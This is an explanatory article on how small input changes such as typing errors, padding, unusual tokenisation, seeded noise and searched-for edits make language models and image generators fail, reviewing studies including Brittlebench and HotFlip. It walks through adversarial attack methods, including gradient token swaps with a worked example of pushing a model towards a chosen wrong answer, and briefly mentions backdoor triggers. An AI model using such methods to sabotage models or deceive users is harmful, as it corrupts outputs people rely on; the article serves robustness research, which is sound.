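# How small input changes make language models and image generators fail

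## What counts as a small change, and where it enters a generative model

A generative model produces new text or a new picture in response to an input. Large language models, which run chatbots and coding assistants, continue a text piece by piece. Diffusion models, which run many image generators, start from random noise and turn it step by step into a picture that fits a written request, the prompt. Both can fail when someone makes a change to the input that a person would overlook or ignore. Researchers call such a change a perturbation. Examples include an edited character, an added scrap of text, and a slight shift in pixel values. Output is erratic when a small perturbation makes it wrong, unrelated to the request, distorted, incoherent or endless.

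Typing errors are a clear example of a small change to text. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) tests 18 open models and includes a question whose correct answer is 500. When the question contains typing errors, a model fails to give that answer in English, German and Russian.

In *A Pilot Study of Query-Free Adversarial Attack against Stable Diffusion*, Zhuang, Zhang and Liu (2023) asked the open image generator Stable Diffusion 1.4 for a black bicycle against a brick wall, then added five meaningless characters to the end of the prompt. The resulting pictures had little to do with bicycles. *CAHS-Attack* (Xia, Dai and colleagues, 2025) opens with the same request, but with a punctuation mark in place of one letter of "bicycle". Both studies used version 1.4, and neither covers a newer generator.

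### Origins in image classification

The research began with classifiers, networks that assign a picture to one of a fixed list of labels. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, took a picture $x$ that a classifier $f$ labelled correctly, chose a wrong label $l$, and looked for the smallest change $r$ that would produce it:

$$\min_r \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r)=l, \quad x+r\in[0,1]^m.$$

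The last condition keeps all $m$ pixel values within the legal range. Solving the problem exactly is hard, so they approximated the solution with a standard optimisation algorithm that balances the size of $r$ against the classifier's loss, which measures how wrong its answer is. They succeeded on every sample they tried, for all the networks they studied, and named the altered inputs adversarial examples. AlexNet, then a leading classifier, labelled a whole set of altered pictures "ostrich", although the alterations were hard to see. An adversarial perturbation is therefore a change that someone has searched for because it makes the model fail.

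Two further results from the same work still shape the field. The first is that changes found by searching for a model's errors do far more damage than random noise. On pictures of handwritten digits, with pixel values between 0 and 1, a classifier still got 51% right after random noise with a standard deviation of 1 had made the digits barely readable. Searched-for changes of about 0.06 reduced its accuracy to zero. The second result is transfer, where a perturbation found on one model also fools another. Changes built to fool one small network made a second network of a different size misread 20.3% of the digits, while stronger random noise caused it no errors.

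The original search was slow. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced it with a single step, the fast gradient sign method:

$$\eta = \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta,x,y)\big).$$

Here $J$ is the loss of a model with weights $\theta$ on input $x$ with correct answer $y$. The gradient $\nabla_x J$ gives, for each pixel, the direction in which the loss rises, and the method moves every pixel by the same small amount $\epsilon$ in that direction. With $\epsilon = 0.007$, the classifier GoogLeNet labeled an image of a panda as a gibbon. On handwritten digits, a much larger $\epsilon$ of 0.25 gave a simple classifier an error rate of 99.9%, though people could still read the digits easily.

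Projected gradient descent repeats that step many times. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it, in essence, as

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal S}\Big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^t,y)\big)\Big).$$

Each round takes a short step of size $\alpha$ uphill on the loss $L$, and the projection $\Pi$ pulls the result back into $\mathcal S$, the set of allowed changes. Mądry and colleagues restarted the procedure from 100,000 random points around each of several pictures and found that the runs ended at very similar loss values. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. This is experimental evidence, not a proof, but it helps explain why the method became the usual benchmark. Work on classifiers continues with *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial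 Perturbations* (2026).

### No single label to flip

A classifier fails when a small change to the input turns a correct label into a wrong one. A generator has no single correct output, since two different pictures of a bicycle can both be good, and so can two differently worded answers. Researchers therefore have to define failure in each study, and their definitions differ a good deal.

Studies of language models often use tasks with known answers. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) altered the questions in public benchmarks and recorded whether each answer stayed correct. This works for multiple-choice questions, mathematics and short programs, but open-ended advice needs another criterion. A study by MIT researchers, reported by MIT News, examined treatment recommendations and found that typing errors or extra white space in patients' messages made a model more likely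 to tell patients to manage their condition themselves.

Image studies disagree more. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) compares three attacks with different goals. ATM tries to change the label that an image classifier gives the new picture. Zhuang and colleagues make the altered prompt as different as they can from the original in the model's internal representation of text, without using the picture during the search. A third attack maximises a statistical distance between batches of pictures generated before and after the change.

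Whether an attack appears to succeed can depend on what is measured. In the experiments of Xia and colleagues on long prompts, an older attack lowered the similarity between the original and altered prompt from 1 to 0.781, which looks like partial success. But the pictures got no worse. Their match with the text rose slightly, from 0.318 to 0.331, and their statistical distance from real photographs fell from 17.95 to 16.34, where lower is better. Measuring only the prompts would have suggested damage that the pictures do not show. Attack success rates, the share of attempts that produce the failure, can also mislead, because 80% in one study and 80% in another may refer to quite different events.

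### The path through a language model

A language model never handles letters directly. A program called a tokeniser first cuts the text into tokens, units that may be whole words, parts of words or single characters, and replaces each with a number from a fixed vocabulary. The model looks up an embedding for each token, a list of numbers that represents it. Many layers of computation combine these embeddings and finally produce a score $z_i$ for every entry $i$ in the vocabulary. A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities for the next token:

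$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/\tau}}.$$

The software then picks a token according to these probabilities (sampling), appends it to the text and runs the model again. The temperature $\tau$ controls how random the choice is. When $\tau$ is near zero, the software almost always picks the most probable token.

The first place a change can enter is the visible text. A typing error that a reader corrects without thinking can alter the model's input considerably, because the tokeniser may have a single token for the familiar spelling but split the misspelling into several. *Beyond Clean Accuracy* (2026) therefore measures how much longer the token sequence becomes after simulated typing errors, as well as how much accuracy falls. Added spaces, line breaks and quotation marks enter at the same point.

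A change can also affect only how the text is divided into tokens, leaving the text itself the same. A word can usually be split in more than one way, and someone who feeds token numbers directly to the model can choose an unusual split. *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (2026) compares prompts split in unusual ways with prompts containing typing errors, which separates the effect of different tokens from the effect of different spelling. Ordinary chatbot users can't choose the split, but their wording determines which tokens appear, and some tokens are risky in themselves.

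Someone who runs the model on their own computer can add small numbers directly to the embeddings, and this change need not correspond to any text. Changes can also enter through pictures if the model accepts them. An image encoder converts pixels into embeddings, and the model processes these together with the word embeddings, so a faint pattern in a photograph reaches the same layers as a sentence would.

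Sampling makes the effect of these changes harder to measure. A model can give different answers when asked the identical question twice, and once one token differs, every later token depends on the different text. To limit this variation, Romanou and colleagues ran Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at temperature zero. But they ran each version of a question only once, so they treat their estimate of how much variation comes from the prompt as an upper bound.

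### The path through an image generator

Stable Diffusion remains the usual subject of image studies because its weights are public. It works in a latent space, a compressed representation much smaller than the picture itself. During training an encoder compresses a picture into a latent array $z_0$, and the training program mixes in random noise $\epsilon$ according to the formula

$$z_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,z_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon,$$

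where $\bar\alpha_t$ shrinks as the step number $t$ grows, until practically nothing but noise remains. A neural network, the denoiser, learns to estimate the noise from the mixture, the step number and a description of the picture.

Generation runs in the other direction. A text encoder turns the prompt into embeddings $c$; in the early versions of Stable Diffusion this is part of CLIP, a model that learned from pictures paired with captions. The program draws the initial noise $z_T$, a random array in which every number follows the standard Gaussian distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. At each step the denoiser estimates the noise twice, once with the prompt and once with an empty prompt $\varnothing$, and combines the estimates:

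$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(z_t,\varnothing,t) + s\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c,t)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,\varnothing,t)\big].$$

The guidance scale $s$, a number above 1, pushes the picture further towards the prompt than the denoiser would on its own. The program removes part of the estimated noise and passes the result to the next step. After the last step, a decoder turns the latent array into pixels.

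The prompt is the obvious place for a small change to enter an image generator, and, as in a language model, a tokeniser processes it first. CLIP accepts at most 77 tokens. If an edit changes the prompt's embeddings from $c$ to $c'$, the empty-prompt estimate stays the same at the first step, and the combined estimate changes by $s\,[\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c',t)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c,t)]$, where $s$ is the guidance scale. At a scale of 7.5, this change is 7.5 times as large as the change in the denoiser's own estimate. Later steps then start from an array that the edit has already changed.

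The other main place a change can enter is the initial noise. Users normally set it through a seed, a number that starts the random number generator. Some samplers, the programs that carry out the steps, add fresh noise along the way. *Attacks and Defenses for Generative Diffusion Models* (Truong, Dang and Le, 2024) contrasts these with DDIM, a faster type whose update adds none. With such a sampler and fixed settings, the prompt and the initial noise completely determine the picture. Experiments on prompts therefore need to hold the noise constant. In the side-by-side pictures from Zhuang and colleagues, each original and its altered counterpart share a seed.

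Small changes can also enter a generator through pictures. When a user asks it to edit a photograph, the encoder compresses the photograph into the latent space, and a faint pattern in the pixels can be carried along. The same is true when someone trains a generator further on a few images.

### How to measure smallness

A claim that a small change broke a model means little unless it states a perturbation budget, the limit on how large the change may be. Each place where a change can enter the model needs its own unit for measuring that limit.

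For pixels, the usual limit applies to the largest change in any single value, written $\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i|\delta_i| \le \epsilon$. An ordinary digital picture stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. A limit of 8/255 lets each value change by at most 8, about 3% of the range, so a value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128. Software clips any value that would fall outside the legal range (*Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, 2019). The limit does not restrict how many pixels change, so in a picture of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, all 150,528 values may change at once. Szegedy and colleagues instead minimised $\|r\|_2$, the square root of the summed squares, which permits a large change in a few pixels if the rest stay the same.

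For text, the common unit is edit distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string into another. It is easy to compute but can badly understate a change in meaning, since one edit turns "boat" into "goat". *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) describes searches that allowed two edits per caption. Some of the altered captions had a new meaning, which the generator drew correctly, so those cases were not generator failures. The remedy was to forbid edits that create new English words. Edit distance also ignores how people type and which keys are adjacent on a given keyboard, as the multilingual typing study points out.

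Some researchers therefore require a small change to be semantics-preserving, meaning that the correct answer or the requested picture stays the same for a human reader. Romanou and colleagues define it by the correct answer, and a language model that judged 2,400 altered questions found only five that had lost crucial information. Such a change can still be large by other measures. Their default setting gives every word a 50% chance of a typing error, so a forty-word question should end up with about twenty misspelt words, which is a much harsher test than a single typo.

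Another measure of a change is how close the two inputs' embeddings are, usually calculated as cosine similarity, $\cos(u,v) = u\cdot v/(\|u\|\,\|v\|)$, which equals 1 when the embeddings point in the same direction. The Brittlebench questions had an average similarity of 0.962 to their altered versions. Attacks on image prompts instead lower the similarity while limiting the number of characters changed. Xia and colleagues replaced three characters and appended three more, and the similarity fell to 0.185 for short prompts. High similarity is weak evidence that a model will treat two inputs alike, because the embeddings often come from a different model. Romanou and colleagues used a separate embedding model, and the accuracy of the tested models fell despite the high similarity.

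Initial noise is harder to fit into this scheme, because every fresh draw is a legitimate input. The test for an altered array is whether it could plausibly have come from the Gaussian distribution. For $n$ independent standard Gaussian numbers, the length $\|z\|_2$ is almost always close to $\sqrt n$. Stable Diffusion 1.4 at its standard picture size has $n = 4\times64\times64 = 16{,}384$, so the length is about 128 and hardly ever falls outside 125 to 131. An array of zeros, whose length is 0, would practically never occur, even though it has the highest probability density. Length alone is not a sufficient test, because a smooth gradient or a repeating pattern can have the right length and look nothing like independent noise.

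Two plausible noise arrays can be far apart. Two independent draws lie about $\sqrt{2n}\approx181$ apart, which is further than either lies from zero. Changing the seed therefore replaces the model's entire noise array, even though the user edits only one number. Mixing an old draw $z$ with a fresh draw $z'$ as $\sqrt{1-a^2}\,z + a\,z'$ makes a smaller change that stays plausible. The result is also a standard Gaussian array, and it stays near $z$ when $a$ is small.

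### Who makes the change, and with what access

Random changes and changes found by search produce very different failure rates, even when they are the same size. In the retokenisation study, a program makes typing errors by picking tokens at random and, in each, doubling a letter or replacing it with a neighbour on the keyboard. Results from random errors estimate what careless users will encounter. Results from a search estimate the worst that a determined person can do, or at least the worst that the search found. Zhuang and colleagues tested both kinds of change, using a CLIP score to measure how well the picture matched the text. Averaged over 20 prompts, the score was 0.277 without any change, 0.271 with five random characters and 0.203 with the five best characters from their search. The random characters had almost no effect, yet Zhang and colleagues describe the searched-for attack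 in their survey as the insertion of "five random characters".

Attacks also differ in how much access they have to the model. A white-box attack can use the model's weights and gradients, which the fast gradient sign method and projected gradient descent both require. A black-box attack has only the outputs, so it must either try many inputs or find a perturbation on another model that may also work on the target. Zhuang and colleagues cite an earlier black-box attack on image generators that needed 10,000 queries for each altered prompt. Their own method and that of Xia and colleagues fall between the two categories because they use the text encoder but not the rest of the generator. The survey classifies the method of Zhuang and colleagues as white-box, while Xia and colleagues call theirs black-box, although both use the same encoder. Such an attack is realistic against generators built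 on CLIP, which is public, but it provides little evidence about a commercial service whose text encoder outsiders cannot examine.

The aim matters too. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong output, a targeted attack only with a particular one. In the fast gradient sign method the difference comes down to a sign, as *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) sets out:

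$$x' = x+\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)) \quad\text{or}\quad x' = x-\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,t)).$$

The left-hand version increases the loss on the correct answer $y$, and the right-hand version reduces the loss on a chosen wrong answer $t$. For an image generator, the target might be an image with one object removed and the background unchanged. Some authors use "targeted" only for prompts that bypass a model's safety filters, which is a separate subject.

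All of this concerns models that nobody has tampered with. In a backdoor attack, someone manipulates the training data or procedure so that the model learns to respond to a trigger, such as an odd word or a small mark in a picture, with an output the attacker chose in advance. The two kinds of failure can look alike from outside, since a few characters ruin the result in both, but a backdoor trigger works because training taught the model to respond to it. Truong and colleagues therefore class backdoors separately from inputs crafted against a model whose parameters the attacker cannot modify.

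## Typing errors, spaces and formatting that change a language model's answer

Most of the unusual text that language models receive is accidental. People mistype words, leave stray spaces and format the same question in different ways, without searching for the version that most harms the model's answer.

Sclar, Choi and colleagues measured the effect of layout alone in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (2023). They wrote rules that vary a prompt's layout without changing the question. The rules alter the capital letters in labels such as "Passage", the punctuation after each label, the spacing between parts and the style of numbering. They tried ten layouts on each of 53 tasks and recorded the spread, the difference in accuracy between the best layout and the worst. The median spread was 7.5 percentage points. The largest was 76 points, with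 Meta's LLaMA-2-13B, which has 13 billion weights. Across 320 layouts, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 had a median spread of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56.

A layout that worked well for one model often worked poorly for another. When LLaMA-2-13B and the larger LLaMA-2-70B scored at least two points apart with one layout, switching to another layout reversed their order, again by at least two points, in 14% of cases. These models are now several generations old.

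### What Brittlebench changes

Brittlebench, a test suite from Romanou and colleagues at Meta, covers newer models and fifteen types of change in four groups. Word-level changes add typing errors or extra spaces, join or split words, or delete small words such as "of" and "the". Padding puts five spaces, quotation marks or line breaks at each end of the prompt. Augmentation adds a persona for the model, an emotional appeal or an explanatory restatement. Paraphrase uses GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to reword the question.

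The main results come from six multiple-choice benchmarks: MMLU and ARC (school and university subjects), GPQA (graduate-level science), MathQA, LogiQA and TruthfulQA (common misconceptions). Two more benchmarks, GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and HumanEval (short programming tasks), require the model to write out its answer. The models are OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and six open models from the Llama and Qwen3 families.

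Romanou and colleagues also checked the language model that judged whether the altered questions had kept their answers. Three experts labelled 35 questions for each of the four riskiest changes on each benchmark, and the model's judgements matched theirs 94% of the time. A few altered questions had lost crucial information, because splitting the phrase "greater than" can change the logic of a question and deleting "of" or "to" can make a relation between quantities ambiguous. To avoid similar changes in meaning, the program that adds typing errors leaves equations alone.

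### Losses by type of change

The table gives accuracy losses in percentage points for prompts without worked examples. Romanou and colleagues averaged accuracy over the six multiple-choice benchmarks for each type of change. Each entry is the loss from the most damaging type in its group, so a typical change in that group does less harm.

| Model | Word-level | Padding | Augmentation | Paraphrase |
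|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.49 | 1.87 | 1.56 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5 | 9.32 | 0.77 | 4.75 | 5.66 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.54 | 5.41 | 0.83 | 0.49 |
| Qwen3 8B | 8.50 | 16.47 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Qwen3 4B | 9.27 | 7.17 | 0.79 | 1.18 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.49 | 6.65 | 1.88 | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 7.08 | 10.51 | 5.31 | none |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.42 | 21.61 | 14.78 | none |

Romanou and colleagues report that average performance fell by up to about 21%. The largest drop in the table is about that size. Llama 3.1 8B fell from 43.48% to 21.87% when the prompt had five quotation marks at each end, losing about half of its correct answers.

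Word-level changes hurt every model by a similar amount, whatever its size. Claude Opus 4.5 lost most from runs of up to ten spaces inside the text, and GPT-5 lost most from typing errors. These results don't show that GPT-5 is more fragile, because the two models' ranges overlap. When Romanou and colleagues resampled the six benchmarks, the 95% interval ran from 4.1 to 17.2 points for GPT-5 and from 4.2 to 10.1 for Claude. GPT-5 also ran with minimal reasoning, so its figures may understate what it can do with more. Both models are about a year old.

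Paraphrasing barely lowered most models' scores, with the exception of GPT-5, and both Llama 3.1 models scored slightly higher on the paraphrased text. This may mean that models cope well with rewording, or that the paraphrases, which GPT-4o wrote in standardised language, were easier to read than the original.

The default setting mistypes about half of all words, so the word-level column can't show the effect of one or two errors. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) gives some idea of that effect for GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. The model's accuracy on a test of general knowledge fell from 82.10% to 74.85% with a typing error in 5% of words, and to 68.78% with errors in 75% of them. Errors in just 5% of words therefore caused more than half of the drop. Different changes can also add up. Romanou and colleagues tested Qwen3 8B on MMLU with pairs of changes, and the worst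 pairs lowered accuracy by about 45 points. The order of the two changes affected the result.

These losses matter for leaderboards, where models often differ by a few points. Applying one type of change altered the order of the six open models in 63% of cases, a figure that excludes GPT-5 and Claude. Quotation marks and line breaks disturbed the order most, with a rank correlation of 0.63 to 0.67 between the old and new order, where 1 means no difference. The correlation was 0.91 for spaces around punctuation. Some models were so close to begin with that a small shift in scores could swap them. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, led Llama 3.1 70B by less than two points on average.

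### Wrong answers and unreadable answers

A program that scores a benchmark can mark a response wrong because the model chose the wrong answer, or because it wrote the right one in a form the program can't recognise. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) raises this problem for studies of prompt wording. It points out that simple matching rules often fail when a response departs from the expected format, and uses a language model to judge whether the response means the same as the correct answer.

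The objection partly applies to Brittlebench, where the scoring program accepts only a letter inside a marked answer field. When the prompt included worked examples and was enclosed in quotation marks, Llama 3.1 8B scored 10.67%. Guessing among four or five options would score higher, so many of its answers were probably missing or unreadable. Claude's results suggest the same. In a separate analysis, Romanou and colleagues left out every question for which the program failed to extract an answer. Claude then scored 92.00% on unaltered questions, compared with 78.64% in the main results. The three most damaging word-level changes together lowered its score by an average of 2.79 points, whereas in the main results they lowered it by between 4.28 and 6.49 points. The separate analysis also pooled all the questions, which gives large benchmarks more weight, so unreadable answers may explain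 only part of the difference.

Qwen3 32B scored 65.05% on unaltered GSM8K questions in Brittlebench, and padding lowered its score to 20.47%. *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations* (Zhuo, Ning and colleagues, 2025) measured 95.6% for the same model on GSM8K with a different prompt and answer format. Romanou and colleagues take the drop in Brittlebench as a sign of unstable reasoning, but trouble with the answer format is at least as likely, because the starting score was already far below what the model can achieve.

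Scoring can't explain everything, though. In their main results, Sclar and colleagues compared the probabilities that the model gave to the valid answers and counted the most probable one as its choice, so an unreadable response was impossible. The large spreads still appeared, and they were even larger when the researchers instead scored the model's text by matching it to the valid answers.

An answer in the wrong form is also a failure for many users, most clearly in programming. On HumanEval, word-level changes reduced Qwen3 32B's score from 37.20% to 0.92% and Llama 3.3 70B's from 47.56% to 1.83%. The models copied the prompt's errors into their code. When the prompt contained split words, a model might write "numbe r" for the variable "number", and the program would not run even though its logic was sound.

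### Hard questions and unstable questions

A model that gets 70% of a benchmark right may fail the same 30% of questions every time, or different ones depending on how each question is typed. The average score is the same in both cases. Romanou and colleagues distinguish them by splitting the variance of the results into two parts.

Let $Y_{ij}$ be 1 if the model answers question $i$ correctly in version $j$, and 0 if it doesn't. Let $m_i$ be the share of versions of question $i$ that the model gets right. Because every result is 0 or 1, the variance within one question is $m_i(1-m_i)$, and the total for $n$ questions is

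$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}(m_i)}_{V_{\text{item}}} + \underbrace{\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n m_i(1-m_i)}_{V_{\text{prompt}}}.$$

The item part is large when some questions are consistently easy and others consistently hard. The prompt part is large when the same question goes from right to wrong as its surface changes. The brittleness score is the prompt part's share of the total:

$$\Pi = \frac{V_{\text{prompt}}}{V_{\text{item}}+V_{\text{prompt}}}.$$

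Suppose a test has two questions in four versions each. The model gets question A right in three versions and question B in none, so the shares of correct answers are $m_A = 0.75$ and $m_B = 0$, and their mean is 0.375. Both shares are 0.375 from the mean, so the item part is $0.375^2 \approx 0.141$. The variance is $0.75\times0.25 = 0.1875$ within question A and zero within question B, so the prompt part is their average, about 0.094. The total is about 0.234, and the brittleness score is $0.094/0.234 = 0.40$.

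By this measure, the prompt accounts for about half the variance in most of the open models, and for more than a quarter in GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. On MMLU and GPQA, it accounts for more than half.

The brittleness score is a share of the variance, so a high score does not mean that a model fails often. For example, a model might always get 98 out of 100 questions right and get the other two right in half of their versions. It would be wrong only 1% of the time, but its prompt part would be 0.005 out of a total of 0.0099, which gives a score of 0.51. That is higher than the score in the two-question example, where the model was wrong more than half the time. Harsher changes also raise the score automatically, so comparisons between models are valid only on the same set of changes. Running each version only once can inflate the score too. The score does not count changes that turn one wrong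 answer into another.

### Reasoning before the answer

A model that writes out its reasoning before answering may detect a typing error and recover from it. Romanou and colleagues tested this on Claude Opus 4.5 with 83,870 questions. Reasoning corrected 3,413 answers that were wrong without it, but made 1,454 correct answers wrong. It had a much smaller effect on brittleness, reducing the loss from word-level changes from 2.79 points to 2.38. The changes also made the reasoning slightly worse, as judged by GPT-5, and lower ratings were associated with more wrong answers.

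*Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports less encouraging results for a newer model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The researchers put one typing error in 10% of the words in four benchmarks, either replacing a character with one from a neighbouring key or swapping two adjacent characters. Without these errors, GPT-5.4 scored about 91% with its reasoning mode on or off. Neighbouring-key errors lowered its score by 9.3 points with reasoning off and 14.7 points with it on. Swapped characters lowered it by 5.0 and 8.7 points respectively. The researchers tested this model on only about 100 questions per benchmark, so it is uncertain whether reasoning makes the damage worse, but neither study found that reasoning removes it.

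### Reading badly corrupted text

To discourage cheating in online exams, Zhuo and colleagues put a meaningless character after every letter of the question text. These characters are invisible on screen but remain when someone copies the text into a chatbot. The tokeniser then has to split the whole question into single letters with the extra characters between them. Given the losses from ordinary typing errors, one might expect a model to fail completely on such text.

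DeepSeek-Reasoner, a model trained to reason at length, scored 94.4% on clean GSM8K questions, 88.5% with one invisible character after each visible one, and 70.6% with three. Other models lost far more accuracy. Qwen3 30B with reasoning fell from 95.6% to 57.5% with one invisible character after each visible one and to 2.2% with three, while Llama 3.1 70B fell from 93.6% to 10.0% with one.

To find the source of the difficulty, Zhuo and colleagues gave the models clean questions split into single-character tokens. Large models did only slightly worse, with Qwen3 32B falling from 95.6% to 93.0% and Llama 3.1 70B from 93.6% to 88.3%. Llama could evidently read letter by letter, so most of its trouble came from the noise. Very small models struggled even without noise, and Qwen3 0.6B fell from 58.9% to 24.0%.

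The effect of the noise also depends on how the tokeniser handles it. When the extra character was a single capital A, Qwen3 30B scored only 3.2%, lower than with two A's after every letter. The tokeniser had merged many of the single A's with neighbouring characters into misleading tokens. When Zhuo and colleagues forced every character into its own token, one A no longer lowered the score more than two did.

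Models sometimes repair such text before they solve the problem. With reasoning mode off, Qwen3 30B wrote out a cleaned version of the question in about two thirds of its responses, and when that version was accurate, it nearly always reached the right answer. Telling it to remove the noise first raised its accuracy from 43.4% to 66.0%, and one worked example raised it to 78.8%. The model wrote the cleaned text in whole words even though the input was in single letters, which suggests that it had already recognised the words and was not copying letter by letter. But when Zhuo and colleagues put a long passage of irrelevant background before each question, accuracy on the noisy version fell from 43.4% to 5.2%, although the same passage barely reduced accuracy on clean text.

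Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Broken Tokens?*, tested the effect of tokenisation alone by keeping the text identical and randomly splitting its words into unusual tokens. Across 20 benchmarks, Qwen-2.5-7B kept 93.4% of its original score, Llama 3.1 8B kept 87.7% and OLMo-2-7B kept 73.1%. Unusual splits improved results on some tasks. Llama's accuracy at adding and subtracting ten-digit numbers rose from 36.5% to 70.2% when the tokens grouped the digits in threes from the right, as people do, instead of from the left.

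This resilience comes from training. A base model has learned only to continue text, and Zheng and colleagues found that such models produced gibberish after unusual splits. Asked for a recipe, one began "I aam glade tio hear". Models with further training on instructions and responses answered normally. Both kinds could repeat an oddly split word correctly more than 90% of the time, but could hardly tell it apart from a real misspelling. A base model probably treats the odd splits as errors and continues in the same style, while a chatbot has learned to write well however badly the user writes. *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* also found a sharp improvement during the instruction stage of OLMo-2's training. Trying several splits of the same programming problem sometimes led to a correct solution that ordinary sampling had missed.

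### When an error matters

Researchers disagree about whether models are resilient or brittle partly because they describe similar results differently. Zheng and colleagues call models extremely robust, and their best one kept 93.4% of its score. Claude Opus 4.5 lost only slightly more, keeping about 92% of its score under its worst word-level change in Brittlebench, but Romanou and colleagues present this as evidence that leading models are still fragile. A model can interpret nearly all altered questions correctly and still lose one correct answer in twelve, which is a small loss for a casual user but a large one for a leaderboard or an automated system that handles thousands of requests.

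The effect of a typing error depends partly on whether the damaged information survives elsewhere in the prompt. Inserting a character after every letter leaves all the original letters in order, while a much smaller error can destroy something that appears only once. Zhu and colleagues tested this on GSM8K problems that models had solved in their clean form. Swapping characters made the answer wrong in 77% of cases when the swaps affected a number, compared with 33% when they affected only words. In problems with an added irrelevant sentence, swapping characters in the relevant part lowered accuracy by 21.0 points, compared with 2.5 points for swaps in the irrelevant sentence. Spoken fillers such as "um" had almost no effect anywhere.

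Some of these drops in accuracy don't reflect mistakes by the model. Swapping the digits of 36 gives 63, which changes the question, but a model that answers the new question correctly is still marked wrong. The results for numbers therefore overstate how much typing errors impair models. Misspelt words also lowered accuracy, however, even though a human reader would usually have understood them.

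It is less clear how far these findings apply outside English. In the study by Zhu and colleagues, neighbouring-key errors lowered scores on a Chinese mathematics benchmark by about 30 points, but Zhuo and colleagues found that inserted characters affected Qwen3 30B less in Chinese than in English, probably because each Chinese character carries more meaning. People who type Japanese or Chinese usually enter sounds and let software convert them into characters, so a slip can produce a valid but wrong word. *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors* (2026) notes that most earlier studies focus on English and contain little on errors of this kind.

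## Text edits found by search that make language models answer wrongly

A random typing error often changes a word that hardly affects the answer, but someone who wants a model to fail can try many edits and keep the most damaging one. The gradient methods used on images don't work directly on text, because they change pixels in small steps and no token lies halfway between "cat" and "car".

Trying every edit is impossible. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a ten-token addition to a prompt can take about $10^{47}$ forms. Even replacing one of those ten tokens leaves 500,000 options, and each needs its own run of the model. Search methods therefore differ mainly in how they choose the few options to test.

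### Estimating the effect of a swap

Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, found a way to use the gradient on text. The gradient $\nabla_e L$ of the loss at a token's embedding $e$ gives an estimate of how the loss changes when another token, with embedding $e'$, takes its place:

$$\Delta L \approx (e'-e)\cdot\nabla_e L.$$

Running the model once forwards and once backwards yields the gradient. After that, the estimate for each possible replacement takes only a short multiplication.

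Suppose a prompt asks for 7 + 5, followed by one extra token, and an attacker wants the model to answer 13. Let $L$ be the loss on the answer 13, so that a lower $L$ makes this wrong answer more probable. To keep the arithmetic short, let embeddings have only two numbers. The extra token's embedding is $(1, 0)$ and the gradient there is $(-2, 1)$. The attacker has two candidate replacements, A with embedding $(1.5, 0)$ and B with embedding $(0, -1)$:

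$$\text{A: } (0.5,\,0)\cdot(-2,\,1) = -1, \qquad \text{B: } (-1,\,-1)\cdot(-2,\,1) = +1.$$

Candidate A should lower the loss and make 13 more probable, while B should do the opposite, so A is the better attack.

The estimate is often wrong because the gradient gives the slope only at the current embedding, and a swap jumps to a different point. Suppose the slope along the first coordinate rises by 12 for every unit moved. The true change for A is then $-1+\tfrac12\times12\times0.5^2=+0.5$, so the swap that looked best makes 13 less probable. Each estimate also assumes that the other tokens stay the same, so two swaps that look good separately may cancel out. Attackers therefore use the estimates only to shortlist candidates, then run the model on each one and keep the one with the best actual loss. *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (Wallace, Feng and colleagues,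 2019) found that testing more candidates for each position greatly improved the attacks.

Ebrahimi and colleagues applied their method to a classifier that reads news articles character by character and sorts them into four topics. They searched for character changes that raised the loss on the correct topic, keeping the ten most promising versions of an article at each stage and changing up to 10% of its characters. For more than 90% of the articles, they found a version that the classifier assigned to a wrong topic with at least 90% confidence. In one article about the South African township of Soweto, changing "mood" to "mooP" alone moved it from world news to science and technology. Random character changes were much less effective.

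People could still read the altered articles. Their median accuracy at naming the topic was 87.49% on clean articles and 85.71% on articles that had fooled the classifier. The classifier did worse because a single edit could move a word's internal representation close to that of an unrelated word. For example, when "local" became "loral", the nearest words were "moral" and "coral".

Whole-word swaps were much less effective when Ebrahimi and colleagues required them to keep the meaning. In tests on a film-review classifier, they allowed only replacements with a similar embedding and the same part of speech. The search then found successful swaps for only 41 reviews, 2% of those the classifier had labelled correctly. Some of these swaps arguably still change the meaning, since replacing "good" with "terrific" makes a review more positive.

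### One trigger for every input

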